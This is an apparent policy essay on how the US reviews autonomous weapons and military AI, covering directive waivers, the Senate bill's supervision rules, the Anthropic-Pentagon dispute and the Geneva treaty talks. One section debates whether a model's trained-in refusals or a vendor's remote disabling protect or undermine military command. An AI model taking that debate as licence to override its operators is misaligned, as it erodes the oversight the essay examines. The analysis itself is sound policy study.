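The ethics item depends on expertise that the Pentagon is short of. According to KJZZ, the division that helps staff apply the department's responsible-AI guidelines had three of its ten authorised posts filled in February 2026, and GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The guidelines are in a memo and are not binding, and officials on four of the ten projects GAO surveyed said their requirements did not follow them.

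### Modifications, waivers and secrecy

If the Army later wanted the Bittern to hunt supply trucks in towns, it would need both reviews again, because the targets and surroundings would differ substantially from those the officials had approved. It is less clear whether retraining the software on pictures of snow would require new reviews, because a changed algorithm needs them only if the change is substantial enough to fall outside the earlier approval. The Army can ask the working group whether a change is that substantial, but it does not have to.

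In cases of urgent military need, any official who takes part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The Army might have a strong case for a waiver if enemy tanks were advancing and it had a warehouse full of Bitterns that had passed their tests. A waiver would not remove the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review. But the directive sets no expiry date for waivers and does not require anyone to report them to Congress, so an emergency measure could become permanent without attracting much attention.

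Legal review is therefore an important check on weapons that skip senior review, including many counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should now finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. Ten days may be enough for a familiar gun on a new mount, but it gives lawyers little time to question engineers about how a new classifier was tested.

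Outsiders cannot tell how strict the senior reviews are, because the public record does not show what share of the weapons examined were rejected. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the process for any particular weapon. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 rewrite clarified the procedure, partly by adding a flow chart and the working group, but imposed no major new limits.

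### An overdue revision

The White House memorandum NSPM-11, dated 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. By early December no revised version appeared to be public. The Pentagon may have finished one without announcing it, as it did with the targeting manual in April. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best available guide to the procedure.

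NSPM-11 gives only general instructions for the revision. The revised directive must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and it must fit the memorandum's wider policy, which directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to make sure that AI is reliable and controllable. Officials could therefore cite the memorandum to support either abolishing the review before development or making tests stricter.

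Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, warned that the update might radically change the American approach. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the existing directive contains general requirements but no specific testing protocols for AI. Just Security favours updating the definitions without overhauling them. Under CSIS's proposed broader definition, the software that directs the Bitterns could need review as well as the drones themselves.

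The Pentagon must now also review the directive every year. Frequent updates would help the directive keep up with the technology, but a drone that took three years to develop might begin under one set of rules and finish under another. A shorter list of fixed requirements, with technical guidance that changes yearly, would cause developers less trouble.

### A new command for autonomous warfare

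On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* notes that the US military has 11 such combatant commands and last added one, Space Command, in 2019. Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's programme for adopting autonomous systems faster, is preparing the new command.

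Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the timetable in a memo of 30 November. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October. The command's approved mission includes building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers.

Accounts differ on how far a new combatant command depends on Congress. Vincent writes that it must be authorised in law. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, though the Senate must confirm the commander and special powers over budgets and purchasing may need legislation. According to the memo, if Congress does nothing, the defense secretary "can delegate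 available authorities as necessary".

A single command could stop the Army and Navy from each paying to develop the same drone, and it could collect failure reports that the services now keep separately. But a command that exists to field drones quickly would be a poor judge of whether a drone was ready. A Senate proposal would nevertheless create a similar command and give it authority over operational testing.

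The command's place in the review procedure is also unsettled. The officials who must submit autonomous weapons for approval under the 2023 directive include the head of Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment. If Autonomous Warfare Command gains similar buying powers, the revised directive should name its commander too. Otherwise the Army and the command might each assume that the other had submitted the Bittern.

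### The Senate committee's rules

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the yearly defence bill that would put much of the directive into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. The committee's Republican majority accepted the draft's rules, which come largely from a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

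The draft keeps the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds detail. People must be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The system must give them enough data to monitor it and keep records of how it selected each target. A central repository would collect records of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

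These rules could conflict with the Bittern's autonomous mode, which is useful when jamming cuts the drone's link and nobody can supervise it or take control. The Army might argue that the 40-minute limit is a way of ending the operation and that drawing the square is a form of supervision. The law would rule out many jam-resistant drones if Congress rejects that reading, but "supervision" would cover a weapon that nobody is watching if Congress accepts it. Congress should specify in the final text whether such limits meet the requirements.

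Bitterns that explode on impact will destroy their logs unless they transmit or eject them first, so the record-keeping requirement would force engineers to solve that problem during design. The incident repository would help reviewers see whether a weapon's failures in use match its test results. But the draft relies on the Pentagon's test office to confirm that weapons work against adaptive enemies, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

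Putting the review into law would bind the defense secretary, who can rewrite a directive without Congress. The draft also bans the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

The bill had not become law by early December. Only the Senate's version included the provision for a new command, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes its prospects as uncertain.

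### Britain's approach

The United Kingdom's main rules for scrutinising military AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024. They cover AI throughout the ministry, including software that only supports decisions. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and refer serious ones to higher levels.

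British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence accepts that this can mean setting limits beforehand instead of watching in real time. It might therefore approve the Bittern if its limits, the square and the 40 minutes, were strict enough for the place.

The main difference is that senior attention depends on the category of weapon in the United States and largely on the level of risk in Britain. The American directive does not cover a targeting program like Maven, but JSP 936 would. British reviewers of such a program could have asked who was responsible for checking the age of its data, which nobody at Central Command seems to have settled before the strike on the school at Minab.

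The British approach also has a weakness. The project team makes the initial risk assessment, and a team that wants its software in service may rate the risk as low. It would be harder for the team to dispute whether a drone picks its own targets. A sensible policy would use both triggers, with automatic senior review for autonomous weapons and a risk-based review for everything else.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

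A company can limit a weapon before any official reviews it, by refusing to supply the software on the buyer's terms. Anthropic tried this in early 2026, when it sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It considered current models too unreliable for such weapons.

According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" and then reached an agreement with OpenAI that refers to existing policy requirements for human control. That wording may give OpenAI less influence than it seems to, because the Pentagon's directive does not require a person to control each engagement and the Pentagon can rewrite it. OpenAI's influence depends largely on whether the agreement refers to the policy in force at signing or to whatever policy applies later.

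For the same reason, the phrase "any lawful use" would allow whatever the law and the reviewers allow. If the three officials approved the Bittern and the lawyers found no fault, the Army could run it on a commercial language model.

The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California ruled in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

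On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November. The two decisions conflict less than their results suggest, because a government can have an unlawful motive for acting against a company that also poses a real risk. Neither decision settles the policy question of how much say a supplier should have.

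### Safeguard or threat to command

Anthropic's supporters can point out that a developer knows its model unusually well. It has seen the model fail in a very wide range of uses, while a shrinking test office may have only a few weeks to examine it. Senior reviews are secret and do not cover software that only recommends targets, so a supplier's contract may be one of the few outside checks. Makers of ordinary equipment also state what their products are fit for. If Anthropic will not vouch for Claude in a weapon, the Army knows about the limit before it depends on the product and can look for another supplier.

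The government can answer that commanders are accountable to an elected president, and through Congress to the public, whereas a company's chief executive is not. If five suppliers each set their own conditions, officers planning an attack would have to interpret five contracts, and might disagree with the companies about what the conditions meant. The Bittern, for instance, is semi-autonomous until someone jams it, so a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons might start to apply only partway through its flight.

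The government also has a security concern. If a company can change its model after delivery, a brigade could find in the middle of a battle that its software no longer accepts an order. The result would be the same whether the company objected to the war, released a faulty update or was hacked. On this argument, the danger is that anyone outside the chain of command can interfere at all, even if the company's intentions are good.

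Much of the disagreement comes from treating contracts and remote switches as the same kind of influence. A commander can plan around a contract that rules out a use in advance, but not around a remote switch. This makes the contract the strongest case for seeing such influence as a safeguard, and the switch the strongest case for seeing it as a threat.

NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* describes this as banning vendors from disabling models without approval. The Pentagon could comply by keeping a copy of a model on its own computers and installing updates only after testing them. However, because the company could not change that copy, it also could not repair it promptly.

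The rule's meaning is less clear for limits that developers build in through training. If Claude has learned to refuse certain requests, it will still refuse them on a military server. An official might say this prevents use of the system, but the refusals could also help make a model predictable. The Pentagon would need to discover them in testing and decide whether it could accept them before troops came to rely on the model.

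The memorandum also directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy. This includes work as a subcontractor, which is relevant to Claude because it has run inside Palantir's Maven. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year where national security requires the relationship, and must report each exception within 30 days to two of the president's assistants. A company that declines a use before signing a contract has not clearly broken any of these policies, but the wording is vague enough that a cautious supplier may stop raising objections.

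The government needs a supplier's warnings even if it rejects the supplier's veto. Suppose a company's tests show that its model misreads 1 in 200 of the written orders that tell the Bittern drone where to search. Over 1,000 missions, about five drones would search the wrong place. The reviewers should know that figure before they approve the weapon, and the company is more likely to tell them if it does not fear losing its other contracts.

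A reasonable rule would require suppliers to disclose such results and state the conditions under which they vouch for the model. Officials would then decide whether to deploy it, and would have to record their reasons if they went beyond those conditions. This would keep the decision within the chain of command while making it harder to ignore the people who know the software best. It would not satisfy anyone who distrusts the officials, and a company could still decline the work.

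### The Geneva talks

Other governments have little influence over a single contract, but they can try to agree on rules for everyone. Their main forum has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding.

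Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the convention's review conference in November 2026 to begin negotiating binding rules. They hoped to finish within a year, but Russian objections defeated the plan, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the United States also opposed a binding agreement.

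On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate". The mandate does not commit any country to a binding protocol. According to A News, the experts may recommend that the result become one, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that possibility was "still open".

Supporters of a treaty think that existing law leaves too much to the judgment of each armed force. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes their case in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), arguing that people who use autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Supporters also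 want rules in place before the weapons become too common to control.

The Lieber Institute sets out the American case against a fixed standard for human judgment. The United States argues that the law of armed conflict already requires human judgment when attackers distinguish targets, weigh civilian harm and take precautions. It says such a standard would put forces that obey it at a disadvantage against enemies that do not, and that commanders and operators remain accountable in any case. It also says the right amount of judgment varies, since a gun defending a ship may need less human input than a drone searching a city. In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

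The two positions are sometimes closer than they sound in speeches, as with the Bittern. It attacks tanks, so a ban on weapons that target people might not cover it, even though the crew inside would die. If its square were small and empty of civilians, it might also be predictable enough to escape the other prohibition. It would then face limits on area and time that the American directive already provides for. Unlike the directive, a treaty would stop the Pentagon from relaxing those limits by itself, and would apply them to Russia if Russia joined.

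The American argument is least convincing on accountability. The Lieber Institute's article itself cites the hurried reviews of Lavender's suggestions in Gaza. Officers there were formally responsible for their decisions, but that did little to ensure they exercised judgment. A treaty requiring only "human control" could have the same defect unless it specified what reviewers must be able to see and how much time they need.

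Because the convention works by consensus, any party can block an agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. It also reports that Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Yet 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee in October for a resolution calling for negotiations.

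Those states could write a treaty elsewhere, as others did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. It could be stricter and might be finished sooner. But the United States and Russia never joined either treaty, and would probably stay out of this one. Supporters would have to hope it changed what other countries were willing to buy, sell or host. A weak agreement that the major powers signed might restrain more weapons, but only if it required something they were not already doing.

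### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

In talks between their leaders, the United States and China have made their own statements about human control, most of which are much less definite than a treaty.

| Date | Statement | In writing? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes, in both governments' accounts |
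| September 2026 | The United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | Announced by the United States |
| November 2026 | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | Yes, in China's account |
| November 2026 | President Trump said he and Xi agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" | No details given |
| November 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Not in any statement released after the talks |

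Axios reported the September announcement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke described China's account and Trump's remark in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), Voice of America noted that there was no written version of what Bessent described.

Even if both governments signed Bessent's statement, they could interpret it very differently. An officer who approves a thousand targets in a day is involved in every decision, and a commander who draws a square on a map and launches a Bittern into it arguably is too. China's broader phrase covers AI in general but does not specify what control requires.

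The nuclear statement is clearer because it concerns one decision that a few people make. It still allows AI in early-warning systems and in the advice a president receives. If software reported incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, the president would still make the decision but would be relying on the software to be right. Neither government can inspect the other's command systems, so each would have to trust that a person was making the decision. The incident channel could be more useful in the short term. If a drone fired on a Chinese ship, an officer in Beijing could use the channel to ask whether anyone had ordered the attack.
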